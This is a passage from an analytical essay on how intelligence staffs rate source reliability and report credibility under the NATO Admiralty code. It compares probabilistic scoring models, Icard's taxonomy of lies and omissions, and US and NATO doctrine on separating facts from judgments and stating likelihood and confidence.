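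*A Framework for Non-Monotonic Reasoning About Probabilistic Assumptions* (2013) discusses a case of this type. Shafer replied that real experts are seldom perfectly reliable, so the fault lies in the weights, not the rule. The paper identifies a deeper problem: the evaluator must judge each source's reliability as if she didn't know what it had reported. She therefore can't use the best reason to doubt the two sources here, which is that they flatly contradict each other. NATO's independence rule has the same effect on the letter grade.

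### Subjective logic

Audun Jøsang designed subjective logic partly to show how long a track record supports an estimate of a source's reliability, which neither a Bayesian probability nor a Dempster–Shafer belief shows. In *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*, he argued that beliefs always belong to individuals, and he called his basic unit an "opinion". An opinion consists of a belief, a disbelief and an uncertainty that add up to 1, plus a base rate, the probability a person would use with no evidence.

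An evaluator can calculate an opinion about a source directly from its file. She adds 2 to the number of checked reports, as a fixed allowance for uncertainty, and divides:

- belief = 16/22 = 0.73
- disbelief = 4/22 = 0.18
- uncertainty = 2/22 = 0.09

To get a single probability, she multiplies the uncertainty by the base rate and adds the result to the belief. With a base rate of 0.5, this gives 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 0.77, the same 17/22 that de Finetti's theorem gave with a uniform prior. The two results agree because an opinion is a Beta distribution written in another form, as *Handling Epistemic and Aleatory Uncertainties in Probabilistic Circuits* (2021) explains.

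| Record | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Probability (base rate 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reports | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 true of 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 13 true of 19 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| 16 true of 20 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.77 |
| 160 true of 200 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.80 |

The extra number separates cases that can get the same grade under the Admiralty code. The sources with one and nineteen checked reports have the same probability, and an evaluator could reasonably give both a C, but the first has a higher uncertainty because she has little evidence about it. A source with no record gets an uncertainty of 1, which corresponds well to F.

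Scoring the bridge report takes another step, which *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) calls discounting. The evaluator multiplies the source's belief and disbelief about the bridge by her belief in the source, and assigns the remainder to uncertainty. If the source states flatly that the bridge is destroyed, her opinion has a belief of 0.73, a disbelief of 0 and an uncertainty of 0.27. With a base rate of 0.10 for destroyed bridges, the probability that the bridge is destroyed is 0.73 + 0.10 × 0.27, or about 0.75.

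This is far from the Bayesian 0.31, although both calculations start from 0.10. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the full strength of the evidence, whereas subjective logic applies the base rate only to the part that the evidence leaves open, so a low base rate reduces a claim's score very little. Discounting also treats the four false reports as uncertainty rather than as evidence against the source. With a base rate of 0.5, the probability that the bridge is down would be 0.86, higher than the 0.77 probability the evaluator gives to the source being right. That is hard to defend, and a staff that adopted the method would need to check its scores against outcomes with particular care.

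To combine two sources, the evaluator converts each opinion back into counts and adds them. Her opinion of 0.73, 0 and 0.27 corresponds to about 5.3 true reports. A second independent source of the same quality doubles this to 10.7, which raises the belief to 0.84. *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (2014) warns that adding dependent evidence counts it twice, so a copied report is as serious a problem here as in the other models.

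Pope and colleagues built subjective logic into a tool for comparing hypotheses, and other researchers have applied the logic to the Admiralty code. In one such proposal, which Icard surveys, the letter is the collector's opinion about the source and the number is the source's own assessment of the information, whereas in the code the number is the evaluator's assessment. Icard objects more broadly that all these models interpret probabilities as degrees of belief.

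### Can the number ignore the source?

In each of these models, the score for a report depends on its source. Samet used this dependence to argue against the independence rule. When the staff has no other information, he argued, the expected accuracy of a report equals the reliability of its source. If 80% of a source's reports are true and nothing else is known about the new one, the best estimate for it is 0.8. Under the code, however, the evaluator has to rate the report B6, where the 6 means "truth cannot be judged", even though the B already gives her a basis for judging it.

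Samet's argument holds only if "no other information" is taken strictly. An evaluator who knows that bridges rarely fall on a quiet night has other information, so the source's usual share of true reports no longer determines the report's probability by itself. The argument works for a report whose content is no more surprising than most of what the source sends. One such report is enough to show that the number can't be both the probability of the report given everything known and independent of the letter.

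The rule makes better sense if the number is meant to exclude the source. The number would then act as a prior based on the other evidence, and the letter as a likelihood ratio. Suppose a 2 stands for 0.70 and a B for a ratio of 4. A reader who multiplies the prior odds by 4 gets a probability of 0.90 for B2, while a 2 from a source with a ratio of 1 stays at 0.70. If the evaluator had already raised the 0.70 to 0.90 because she trusts the source, the reader would count the source twice and get 0.97. But on this reading the 2 is not the probability that the report is true, although its label is "probably true".

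A report's content also affects the estimated reliability of its source. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, the bridge source starts with a 0.60 probability of being reliable. After it reports the unlikely event that the bridge was destroyed, that probability falls to 0.23, because a random answer is now the more likely explanation. Confirmation from a second independent source raises it to 0.48, and a third raises it to 0.66, above its starting value. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch tested this model on people who received reports of an unlikely claim and found support for it. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) also treats source and content as influencing each other.

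A good reason not to let evaluators change the letter this way is that the revision depends on what they believed beforehand. A colleague who had given the destruction a prior of 0.90 would raise the same source from 0.60 to 0.73 on the same report. Each evaluator would come to trust the sources who agreed with them, and one with a mistaken picture of the enemy would mark down the people who could correct it. A staff can avoid this by changing the letter only when somebody has checked a report.

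Samet proposed scoring reports separately from rating sources. Each report would carry a single figure for how likely it is to be true, based on everything known, including its source. The staff would still keep a reliability figure for each source, perhaps a separate one for each subject, and use it to decide whom to ask next. If they knew only the source of a report, they would use the source's reliability figure as the report's score.

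## Can a belief score separate facts from interpretations?

Samet wanted a single figure for each report, which would be easier to use than a letter and a digit but would still be somebody's degree of belief. A score of 0.31 for the bridge report seems to be entirely interpretation, which would conflict with NATO's rule of separating facts from interpretations. Icard raised this as an objection to the models that researchers have proposed for scoring reports, and he offered a remedy.

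### The argument

Icard states the objection in a few sentences of his 2024 paper. Set out in full, it has four steps:

1. Models that score reports with Bayes' rule, Dempster–Shafer theory or subjective logic treat probabilities, at least implicitly, as degrees of belief.
2. A degree of belief is evaluative. It expresses how an officer judges a message and does not describe the message.
3. NATO requires officers to mark the difference between fact and interpretation.
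4. These models therefore cannot ensure that officers meet the requirement, unless they add a description of the message to the evaluation.

In his 2023 paper, Icard blamed the Admiralty code for officers' failure to separate facts from interpretations, because the code gives them no way to describe information without evaluating it. If he is right, replacing a rating such as B2 with a belief score such as 0.31 would still give officers only an evaluation.

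The argument is sound if it means that no score can satisfy the rule by itself, but it would take a further argument to show that a score and a list of facts together cannot. An officer who writes "my degree of belief that the bridge is destroyed is 0.31" has told the reader that the number is an interpretation, which is all the rule requires of the number. Her score doesn't show which facts it is based on, but other lines of the report could.

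If the inputs came from counts, the 0.31 would be a relative frequency, so one might also deny that the models express degrees of belief. But that would not satisfy Icard either, because he doesn't use "descriptive" to mean a frequency.

### Truth and honesty

In his doctoral thesis, *Lying, Deception and Strategic Omission*, Icard (2019) called truth and honesty the facts about a message. On this view, credibility and reliability are an officer's interpretations of those facts.

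He allowed three values for each. The content of a message is true if it corresponds to the facts, false if it doesn't, and indeterminate if its wording is too vague to be clearly either. A source is honest if he says what he believes, dishonest if he says the opposite, and imprecise if he says less than he could.

The two middle values, indeterminate and imprecise, are easy to confuse. In the thesis, an intelligence officer questions a source about his country's new nuclear submarines. Asked how many there are, the source says "many", which might mean five or twenty, so the content is indeterminate. Asked who runs the programme, he says "some General at the Admiralty". That answer is either true or false, but the source has withheld the name, so he is imprecise. Icard took the underlying idea from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people in a conversation expect one another to say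 only what they believe and to be as informative as the occasion requires. An imprecise source says what he believes but gives less information than the occasion requires.

Combining the values gives nine types of message. The table lists them from best to worst, following the 2024 paper's order, with a bridge report for each.

| Type | Source | Content | A bridge report of this type |
|---|---|---|---|
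| Information | Honest | True | He saw the bridge fall and says that it is destroyed. |
| Error-avoidance | Honest | Indeterminate | It was dark and he could not judge the damage, so he says that the bridge is "badly hit". |
| Omission | Imprecise | True | He knows which bridge fell but says only that "a crossing" is down. |
| Misinformation | Honest | False | He mistook a decoy fire for the burning bridge and says that it is destroyed. |
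| Mixed | Imprecise | Indeterminate | He knows the exact damage but says only that there was "some trouble" on the river. |
| Subjective lie | Dishonest | True | He thinks the bridge is standing and says that it is destroyed. Aircraft hit it an hour ago without his knowing. |
| Dissimulation | Imprecise | False | The staff wrongly thinks the bridge is impassable. He knows that a few lorries cross each night but says loosely that "nothing gets over it". |
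| Half-truth | Dishonest | Indeterminate | He knows that only the footway is gone and says that the bridge is "out of action", so that the staff will rule it out for lorries. |
| Objective lie | Dishonest | False | He knows that the bridge is standing and says that it is destroyed. |

Dissimulation is the hardest type to illustrate. According to the thesis, which called it "positive omission", the source wants to preserve an existing false belief but never says anything he believes to be false. His statement can then be false only if he is speaking loosely or is mistaken.

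The ranking depends on both the content and the source's intentions. Icard ranks misinformation above a subjective lie because misinformation is an honest mistake, while the liar is trying to deceive. A commander might well prefer the lie, because acting on the one in the table sends the column round a bridge that really is down, whereas acting on the honest mistake sends it on a pointless detour. Icard's order is also defensible, since the staff will have to deal with the source again. Either order reflects what someone values in a message, so the ranking is evaluative even if the types are not.

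### A logic that starts from credibility

An officer can't tell from the types how to rate a message when it arrives. Icard designed a logic for this that starts from credibility and uses reliability only to adjust it, because experiments suggested that officers weigh the two this way.

The officer lists the possible states of the world and orders them by how plausible she finds them. She gives degree 6 to the states in which none of her evidence holds. The most plausible of the rest get degree 1, the most plausible of those still left get degree 2, and so on to degree 5. A message is credible to degree 2, for example, if it is true in every state of degree 2.

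Then she rates the source, and the letter moves the states up or down:

| Source | Degree of a state where the message is true | Degree of a state where it is false | If the state had degree 6 (message true / false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | falls by 3 | rises by 3 | 1 / 5 |
| B | falls by 2 | rises by 2 | 2 / 4 |
| C | falls by 1 | rises by 1 | 3 / 3 |
| D | rises by 1 | falls by 1 | 4 / 2 |
| E | rises by 2 | falls by 2 | 5 / 1 |
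| F | no change | no change | 6 / 6 |

A lower degree means greater plausibility, and any result below 1 or above 5 counts as 1 or 5.

In Icard's example, a source from a hostile country says, "My country is building 8 nuclear submarines." The officer considers two pieces of evidence, that the country has received eight submarine hulls and that it has decided to buy new reactors. The message and each piece of evidence may be true or false, which makes eight states. Icard supposes that she gives them the degrees in the second column below and then rates the source D, "not usually reliable". The last column, which applies his rules to a source rated B, is added for comparison.

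| Evidence that holds | Before the rating (building / not building) | Source rated D | Source rated B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hulls and reactors | 1 / 5 | 2 / 4 | 1 / 5 |
| Hulls only | 2 / 4 | 3 / 3 | 1 / 5 |
| Reactors only | 3 / 3 | 4 / 2 | 1 / 5 |
| Neither | 6 / 6 | 4 / 2 | 2 / 4 |

Suppose that only the hulls have arrived. Before she considers the source, the state in which the country is building the submarines has degree 2 and the alternative has degree 4. After the D rating both have degree 3, so she can no longer tell them apart. Icard notes that this loses information, but that the rating also adds some when she has no evidence, because she now leans towards thinking that the message is false.

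That gain is doubtful. A source who is wrong more often than right can still be worth listening to if he reports unlikely events. Suppose that 40% of his reports are true and that he reports events the staff would expect only one time in ten. Each report then raises the probability of the event from 0.10 to 0.40, a likelihood ratio of 6. He deserves a D by NATO's definition, but Icard's rule would count his report against the event even though it makes the event more likely.

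The rules also give odd results when an officer applies them directly to the two characters of a rating. For B2 she subtracts 2 from 2 and gets 0, which becomes 1 because the scale stops there. In the code, 1 means "confirmed by other sources", but nobody has confirmed the bridge report. Eleven of the 36 possible ratings get a score of 1, including A6, where the staff has nothing to compare the report with. Grade 1 was one of the few parts of the code that recorded something close to a fact, but as a final score in this logic it means only that the officer finds the message highly credible.

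Icard preferred degrees to probabilities partly because officers disagree about which probability a word like "possible" stands for. In the thesis he argued that agreeing on the numbers wouldn't be enough, since the stakes also affect how people read them. He cited an experiment by Pighin and colleagues in which people rated a 1 in 307 chance that a child has Down syndrome as more likely than a 1 in 28 chance that a child has insomnia. This is a problem for anyone who sends probabilities to a commander, but a degree from 1 to 6 also has a drawback, because a staff can't check it for calibration.

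### From scores back to types

Icard then connects the logic with the nine types. He uses experiments on how people read the labels to sort them into positive (1 to 3 and A to C), neutral (6 and F) and negative (4 to 5 and D to E) groups. He matches the number groups with the three values of truth and the letter groups with the three values of honesty.

He averages the grades in each group, which gives 2 for grades 1 to 3 and 4.5 for grades 4 and 5, and places grade 6 halfway between, at 3.25. Source letters A to C lower a message's score by 2 on average, and D and E raise it by 1.5. For a message graded 6, he instead averages the fixed results in the logic's rules, which gives 2 with a source from A to C and 4.5 with a D or E. For an F source, he averages the results for the other two letter groups. A message graded 1 to 3, for example, scores 1 with a source from A to C and 3.5 with a D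 or E, so it scores 2.25 with an F.

| | Numbers 1–3 ("true") | Number 6 ("indeterminate") | Numbers 4–5 ("false") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters A–C ("honest") | Information, 1 | Error-avoidance, 2 | Misinformation, 2.5 |
| Letter F ("imprecise") | Omission, 2.25 | Mixed, 3.25 | Dissimulation, 3.75 |
| Letters D–E ("dishonest") | Subjective lie, 3.5 | Half-truth, 4.5 | Objective lie, 5 |

All nine scores differ, and from lowest to highest they follow the ranking he had given the types. He concludes that the descriptive types can be recovered from the evaluative scores, and that the logic could help officers classify messages more objectively.

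The agreement is not very impressive, because any sensible scoring would get 27 of the 36 comparisons between the nine types right. In those 27, one type is at least as good as the other on both truth and honesty. Only the other nine comparisons test the method, and their results depend on choices Icard made. For example, in the ungrouped logic, an F does not change the score. Had he kept that rule, the row for F would be 2, 3.25 and 4.5, so omission would tie with error-avoidance and dissimulation with half-truth.

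Icard's earlier attempt, in his thesis, gave a different result. He matched "indeterminate" with grade 4 and "imprecise" with grade D, and left out 6 and F, reasoning that the type can't be judged if the content or the source can't be. With that grouping, four types (mixed, dissimulation, half-truth and objective lie) scored 5, and he called for finer rules to separate them.

### Are the types facts?

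Even a perfect match between scores and types would not turn an officer's judgement into a fact. If she rates a report E5 and the table converts this into "objective lie", the new label is a strong claim about the bridge and the source's mind, but it rests on the same evidence as the E5 rating. The thesis comes close to this view when it describes pairs of ratings as "subjective assessments of message types" and explains that content counts as true, or a source as honest, on the evidence the officer has.

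Some of the conversions are plainly wrong. These examples apply the definitions in the 2024 paper and do not come from a published critique:

- A new agent sends his first report, and he is telling the truth as fully as he can. The staff rates it F2. The table makes it an omission, in which the source is hiding something.
- A double agent with a perfect record tells his one important lie, and it contradicts what the staff already knows. The staff rates it A5, and the table makes it misinformation, an honest mistake.
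- A usually reliable source says flatly that the bridge is destroyed, and the staff has nothing to compare this with. The rating is B6. The table makes it error-avoidance, although there was nothing vague about the report.
- An honest observer with poor eyesight has been wrong so often that he has a D. He is wrong again, and the table makes him a liar.

The eyesight case arises because the letter measures whether a source's reports turn out true, and a source can fail at this without lying. The thesis avoids the problem by assuming that its sources are competent. The B6 case seems more serious, because when nearly any report arrives, its content is definitely true or definitely false and the staff doesn't know which. The taxonomy has no place for this. "Indeterminate" was supposed to describe the wording of a message, but in the 2024 grouping it also covers the staff's ignorance. The thesis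 was right to leave out 6 and F. An officer who thinks a report has a 0.31 probability of being true shouldn't be resolute about it, although Icard also counted it an advantage that fewer categories make officers decide more resolutely.

The types do become useful once the staff has found out what happened. If a photograph shows the state of the bridge and the staff later learns what the source believed, it can file the report under one of the nine types as a matter of record, with the occasional dispute over a half-truth. This would improve the track record, since it matters a great deal whether the bridge source's four false reports were honest mistakes or lies. The staff could check a report's truth fairly often but its honesty much less often, since checking honesty requires knowing what the source believed.

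By the same standard, the track record is not the kind of description Icard wants, because the count of 16 in 20 does not establish whether this report is true or whether the source believes it. A staff that switched from the subjective to the frequency reading would have more objective inputs but still could not fill in any cell of the taxonomy.

The evidence that officers cannot follow the rule also has a gap. The experiments that Icard describes measured how far officers agreed with one another or with an instructor, how closely their letters and numbers went together, and which probabilities they attached to the words. None of them, on his account, had officers sort statements into facts and interpretations. He infers that officers cannot follow the rule from their confusion about what the grades mean, which makes it hard to see how they could use the grades to tell facts from interpretations.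 This is some reason to doubt that the grades help officers make the distinction. But two officers can disagree about whether "possibly true" means 0.4 or 0.6 while both knowing that a statement with that grade is an interpretation.

### Other ways to follow the rule

A staff could also follow the rule by changing what goes around the score. De Finetti's distinction between events and probabilities suggests one way, though he died long before Icard's papers, so what follows is an application of his view and not a published reply. The evaluator lists the evidence as fact and labels every probability as her opinion:

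- Fact: At 06:00 the source reported by radio that the bridge is destroyed.
- Fact: Sixteen of his 20 checked reports were true, including 11 of 12 on infrastructure.
- Fact: The staff has no photograph of the bridge from after the reported attack.
- Opinion: Before the report, the probability that the bridge had fallen was 0.10. The source would report a real destruction with probability 0.8 and a false one with probability 0.2.
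- Opinion: The probability that the bridge is destroyed is now 0.31.

This accepts everything in Icard's argument except the idea that the description has to come from the scoring model. The statement "the bridge is destroyed" rightly appears only as something the source said and as the subject of a probability. It is an event in de Finetti's sense, either true or false, but the staff can't yet report it as a fact. De Finetti's distinction between events and probabilities therefore doesn't quite match NATO's distinction between facts and interpretations, and an officer who treated them as the same might enter an unverified claim as a fact.

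Interpretation can also appear in the lines marked "fact", which is a harder problem. If the evaluator wrote that a second, independent source had confirmed the report, "independent" would be a judgement, and it would be wrong if both sources had got their information from the same person.

Someone who prefers the frequency view would put more weight on the counts. This too is an inference from the general view, not a reply that a frequentist has made to Icard. The staff would replace the B with the record, 16 of 20, and the rules of the count. Another officer could then repeat the count, which he could not do with "usually reliable". But this approach offers little to replace the 2, which concerns one bridge on one night, and it may tempt a staff to leave out knowledge that nobody has counted, such as the source's job at a railway depot.

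That temptation is one of the main complaints of Gelman and Hennig (2015), in *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics*. They are statisticians, and they argue that worry about seeming subjective leads researchers to ignore relevant information or to hide the choices they have made. They also object that people use both words partly to describe a method and partly to praise or condemn it. They would therefore drop the two words wherever possible and use more specific virtues:

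| Instead of | Ask for |
|---|---|
| Objectivity | Transparency, consensus, impartiality, correspondence to observable reality |
| Subjectivity | Awareness of multiple perspectives, awareness of context |

The new terms are meant to be compatible. A method can be transparent and also take account of several points of view, whereas people tend to assume it must be either objective or subjective.

Their examples come from their own work, and one, a drug study, applies well to source ratings. In that study, they wrote a note to explain each prior. One prior described the average of a patient measurement on a logarithmic scale. They centred it on 50 because the average should be near 50, and chose its spread to show that they were fairly sure the average lay between 40 and 60. For another prior, they admit in the note that they used the values they "were given earlier". They call this "painfully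 honest justification", and think that labelling the priors subjective or objective would miss the point. An evaluator could explain her 0.10 for the bridge in the same way. "Two of the 20 bridges in this sector fell in the last comparable attack" would be a good note. "The previous evaluator used this figure" would be a poor one, but the reader would still learn something from it.

Another example is a choice with no correct answer. Hennig and a colleague grouped American households by wealth, and used logarithms because the step from $1,000 to $2,000 of savings seemed comparable to the step from $1 million to $2 million. Many households had no savings, and zero has no logarithm, so they first had to add a constant to every figure. If the constant is 1, the gap on the log scale between nothing and $100 is more than six times the gap between $1,000 and $2,000, and households without savings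 form their own group. If it is 200, the gap between nothing and $100 is the smaller of the two. Gelman and Hennig don't think there is a true value. They think the researcher should choose one that suits the purpose, say why, and show how much the result depends on it. The line between a B and a C is the same kind of choice. NATO sets no cut-off, and a staff that put it at 75% would be adopting a convention that made its letters easier to check.

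Gelman and Hennig also defend a poll of people who chose to answer questions on an Xbox games console before the 2012 US presidential election. Critics objected that only a random sample supports conclusions about all voters. Gelman and Hennig answered that about 90% of the people in random telephone samples don't respond, so those polls depend on volunteers too, and pollsters have to adjust for who is missing in both cases. A source's checked reports aren't a random sample of his reports either, so the share of 16 in 20, which looks like the most objective figure in the file, needs the same kind of adjustment.

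Gelman and Hennig wrote about statistics in general, not intelligence, and published before Icard, so their paper is a reply to him only by extension. A contributor to *Some discussions on the Read Paper "Beyond subjective and objective in statistics"* (Celeux, Jewson and colleagues, 2017) doubted that changing the terms would make the subjective side of statistics any clearer to everyday users. The same doubt applies here, because an officer with ten minutes to evaluate a radio message needs to know what to write in which box, and she can't work that out from the phrase "awareness of multiple perspectives".

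Their approach is also hard to reconcile with the rule, because they hold that people reach facts only through observation, which already involves preconceptions. On that view the line between fact and interpretation is a matter of degree, whereas NATO asks officers to draw it sharply. One workable compromise is to ask whether another officer with the same file could check each line in a report. He could check that 16 of the 20 reports were true, given the rules of the count, but he could check only the reasons for the 0.10, not the figure itself. A claim that two sources are independent falls somewhere between the two, and an officer who makes it should add how she knows.

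## What the official rating rules say

An officer can ask whether a colleague with the same file could check a given line in a report, and can ask the same about the official definitions of the grades. Under some phrases in these definitions the evaluator records a fact, and under others a frequency or an opinion. Documents that define the same code differ on which of these the evaluator should record. The documents are good evidence of what staffs tell their evaluators to do, but they don't show whether the evaluators do it.

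### The letters

The U.S. Army field manual *Human Intelligence Collector Operations* (FM 2-22.3, 2006) has its own version of the code in an appendix. Wikipedia's *Intelligence source and information reliability* condenses the criteria. The table compares some of them with phrases from *STANAG 2511* and the ratification draft of AJP-2.1, NATO's doctrine for intelligence procedures.

| Phrase | Grade and document | What the evaluator records |
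|---|---|---|
| The staff has not used the source before | F, *STANAG 2511* | A fact about the staff's files |
| Not enough information to judge the source | F, U.S. Army | An opinion about the evidence |
| "More often than not unreliable" | D, *STANAG 2511* | A frequency below one half |
| Significant doubts, but valid information in the past | D, U.S. Army | An opinion, and the fact of some true reports |
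| "History of mostly valid information" | B, U.S. Army | A frequency with no figure |
| The report comes from a different source than the existing information | 1, *STANAG 2511* | A fact about origins, if the evaluator can trace them |
| Likelihood "regarded as sufficiently established" | 2, *STANAG 2511* | An opinion |
| Marked conflict with the target's established behaviour | 5, *STANAG 2511* | A comparison with the file, and an opinion about how large the conflict is |
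| "Completely credible" | 1, NATO draft | An opinion |

The Army's definitions of C and D both describe a source that has provided valid information in the past, and they differ only in how strongly the evaluator doubts the source. A source with 8 true reports out of 20 is a clear D under NATO's 2003 definition, but an Army evaluator could give it a C or a D. The Army's B is easier to check against a record, but it is also generous. The fuller wording in Wikipedia's *Admiralty code* requires the source's information to have been valid "most of the time", so a source with 11 true reports out of 20 would qualify if the evaluator's doubts were minor.

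The Army's evaluators also have to consider a source's authenticity, trustworthiness and competency. This is an improvement because it distinguishes an honest observer with poor eyesight, who lacks only competency, from a double agent, who lacks trustworthiness. But evaluators still give one letter for all three, so a reader who sees a D can't tell which was in doubt.

The NATO draft lists the twelve labels without defining them. Under it, the staff grade the "collection capability" instead of the source, since they may be rating a drone or a radar. A sensor's rating depends partly on what is known about its accuracy, which is closer to a frequency than anything in the 2003 definitions. If a radar identified 90 of 100 test vehicles correctly, the staff have a count made under known conditions, which they almost never have for an agent.

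Evaluators should also consider whether the source had access to what it reports, but the draft doesn't assign access to either the letter or the number. Access is hard to assign because it depends on both the source and the claim. The bridge source can see bridges from his railway depot, but not troops. If access counts towards the letter, he needs a different letter for each subject, and if it counts towards the number, the number depends on the source, which the independence rule forbids.

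### How grade 1 changed

The 2003 test for a rating of 1 is that the reports certainly come from different sources, and another officer can repeat this test. Read literally, it covers only where the reports came from. The requirement that they agree comes from the label, "Confirmed by other sources".

The draft of AJP-2.1 changed the label for a grade of 1 to "Completely credible" without giving a new criterion. An evaluator who learned the code from the 2003 standard could keep applying the old test, while one who had only the draft could give a 1 to a single unconfirmed report that she found entirely convincing. The new label could therefore loosen the standard for a 1, even if nobody at NATO intended that.

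NATO published the final version of AJP-2.1 in June 2016. Its general intelligence doctrine of February 2016 still called grade 1 "Confirmed by other sources", so if the final AJP-2.1 kept the draft's wording, NATO gave the same grade two names within four months. A standards catalogue now lists the June edition as inactive and dates newer editions to 30 November 2021 and 4 May 2022. NATO restricts access to both, and their wording of grade 1 is not public.

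The Army gives information a grade of 1 only if it is logical, consistent with other relevant information, and confirmed by independent sources. The consistency requirement partly resolves Samet's puzzle about sources that confirm one another on a highly improbable item, since such an item will often conflict with what the staff already knows. But it also means that a true report of something surprising may never receive a 1, however many independent witnesses there are.

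### Where NATO puts the facts

In the NATO draft, staff first evaluate each item by rating it, analysts then examine the rated items for "significant facts", and interpretation comes last. The draft sets no minimum grade for treating an item as a fact, so one analyst could treat a B2 as a fact and another could refuse to without either breaking a rule. An item may also have no rating, because a footnote allows analysts to evaluate it mentally instead of formally.

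The finished assessment has to highlight what the staff knows as fact, what it does not know, and what is analytical assessment. Listing the gaps in knowledge separately is useful because it distinguishes ignorance from both fact and opinion, which Icard's nine types of message did not do.

The draft also defines interpretation as "an objective comparison" based on common sense, life experience and military knowledge. Officers have different life experience, so "objective" can't mean that they would all reach the same result. It seems to mean fair-minded, because the next paragraph warns against bias and the inclination to exclude the unexpected. Gelman and Hennig complained about this use of the word as praise. An officer could easily conclude from it that a careful interpretation is not an opinion.

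### The American directive

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets standards for all US intelligence agencies. Its *Analytic Standards*, or Directive 203, was issued in January 2015 and replaced a 2007 version. Later amendments deal with matters such as annual training and the ombudsman for analysts' complaints. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives*, which has entries into 2025, still lists the January 2015 version.

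Directive 203 applies to finished analysis and the Admiralty code to single reports, but the directive contains a rule similar to the fact-interpretation rule. Analysts must distinguish underlying intelligence information from their own assumptions and judgments. An assumption is a supposition that frames or supports an argument, and a judgment is a conclusion based on information, analysis and assumptions. If an argument depends critically on an assumption, the analyst should state the assumption and explain what would follow if it were wrong.

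For the bridge, the division might look like this:

- Information: At 06:00 the source reported by radio that the bridge is destroyed.
- Assumption: The enemy does not control the source.
- Judgment: The bridge is probably destroyed. If the enemy does control the source, the report is no reason to think so.

The first category is "information", which describes what a staff receives better than NATO's "fact" does. A report is information whether or not it is true, so an analyst can file it under that heading without endorsing what it says about the bridge. Separating assumptions from judgments is also an improvement, because staffs often assume independence and loyalty without noticing.

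This ODNI directive does not grade sources by letter. Analysts instead describe in words what affects a source's quality, including its access, motivation, possible bias and expertise, the age of the information, and the chance of deception. This answers part of Icard's complaint, since readers learn about the source as well as the analyst's verdict. But terms like "possible bias" still involve judgement, and writing a description takes longer than assigning a letter.

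### Likelihood and confidence

Under Directive 203, analysts express uncertainty as likelihood and as confidence. They describe how likely an event is with one of seven terms, each of which has a percentage range. Their confidence reflects the basis for the judgment, including the logic, the quantity and quality of the sources, and their understanding of the topic. Analysts must not state a confidence level, such as "high confidence", in the same sentence as a degree of likelihood.

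In a 2019 paper, National Intelligence University (2024) researchers called likelihood and confidence "separate but not separable". In their example, an analyst writes that Sylvania will almost certainly invade Freedonia tomorrow, then adds that she has low confidence in this judgment. They thought this nonsensical, though "probably" with moderate confidence would be plausible. They reasoned that the same factors matter just as much for both measures, so an analyst with poor sources should not be almost certain.

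Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, defended separating likelihood from confidence in 2013, after senior readers complained that confidence statements confused them. He argued that readers should be able to distinguish how likely an event is from how firmly the analyst holds that view, which depends mainly on trust in the sources. The 2015 directive adopted his rule that the two be stated in separate sentences. According to the National Intelligence University paper, the confusion continued, and analysts seem to choose "moderate" confidence by default.

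*Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) offers a stronger defence than Cardillo's. It separates three things that "confidence" can mean: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people disagree, and how much new information could change the estimate. The third can vary while the probability stays the same. Under a uniform prior, an evaluator gives a 0.50 probability that the next report is true, both for an untried source and for a source with 10 true reports out of 20. If each source then sends two true reports, her probability rises to 0.75 for the untried source but only to 0.54 for the other. A staff therefore learns more by checking the untried source, which it could not tell from the 0.50 alone.

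This defence fails near the ends of the scale. A coherent person's present probability is the average of the probabilities she might hold after new evidence arrives, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. If her probability is 99%, she can give at most a 2% chance to evidence that would lower it to 50% or less. If it is 60%, she can give such evidence a chance of up to 80%. So in this sense of confidence, a 99% judgment cannot coherently be held with low confidence, but a 60% judgment can be held with almost any level of confidence.

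If confidence means the reliability of the evidence, it can make sense to call a judgment highly likely but give it low confidence. Suppose a source of dubious reliability reports that the enemy's commander has defected, and such rumours are hardly ever true. An analyst can be 99% sure that the report is false, although her only information is poor. The NATO draft defines low confidence as fragmentary information or a source of dubious reliability, so her judgment is highly likely but has low confidence. Under Directive 203 she could claim higher confidence, because the directive also counts her understanding of the topic. Whether the objection succeeds depends on how confidence is defined, and ODNI doesn't define the levels.

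The two scales also fit the two readings of probability awkwardly. Confidence levels began in the 1950s as something like margins of error on estimated numbers, such as Soviet production figures, where a frequency reading is natural. Analysts later applied them to single events. On de Finetti's view, there is no unknown true probability that an analyst's 0.6 could differ from. She can still say how much evidence her 0.6 rests on and what would change it, which seems to be the most useful information a confidence level could convey. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried giving a percentage for the judgment and a letter for the analyst's confidence in the source material, but it dropped the experiment.

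### Scales that differ between countries

The same probability can have different names on the two sides of the Atlantic:

| Probability | NATO draft | ODNI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | Highly unlikely | Very unlikely |
| 0.15 | Unlikely | Very unlikely |
| 0.42 | Even chance | Unlikely |
| 0.58 | Even chance | Likely |
| 0.85 | Likely | Very likely |

An American analyst who writes "likely" to mean 0.58 may lead a NATO reader to assume a probability of at least 0.60 and perhaps as high as 0.90. On both scales, adjacent ranges also share end points, so in the draft 0.60 counts as both an even chance and likely.

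The NATO research group SAS-114, led by the Canadian defence scientist David Mandel, compared the standards of several countries and found differences of this kind in their scales for sources, probability and confidence. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) add in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* that organisations have tested only a few of their official vocabularies on readers. Police use other scales. The College of Policing's *Intelligence report*, which is guidance for British forces, has three grades for a source. The top grade, "reliable", applies when the officer believes the source to be competent and when its information is generally reliable, so the word combines an opinion with a frequency.

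In *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production*, Irwin and Mandel (2019) object to the scales themselves. They argue that the criteria are too imprecise to guide an evaluator's subjective judgement, and that the fixed grades hide that judgement. They propose that evaluators state a numerical probability that the information is accurate, work more closely with the people who collected it, and reassess it as more arrives. This is close to Samet's proposal of a single figure, and they accept that the figure is an opinion. The comparison of the texts supports their criticism of imprecision, though a phrase like "more often than not" shows that rule writers can word a verbal grade precisely.

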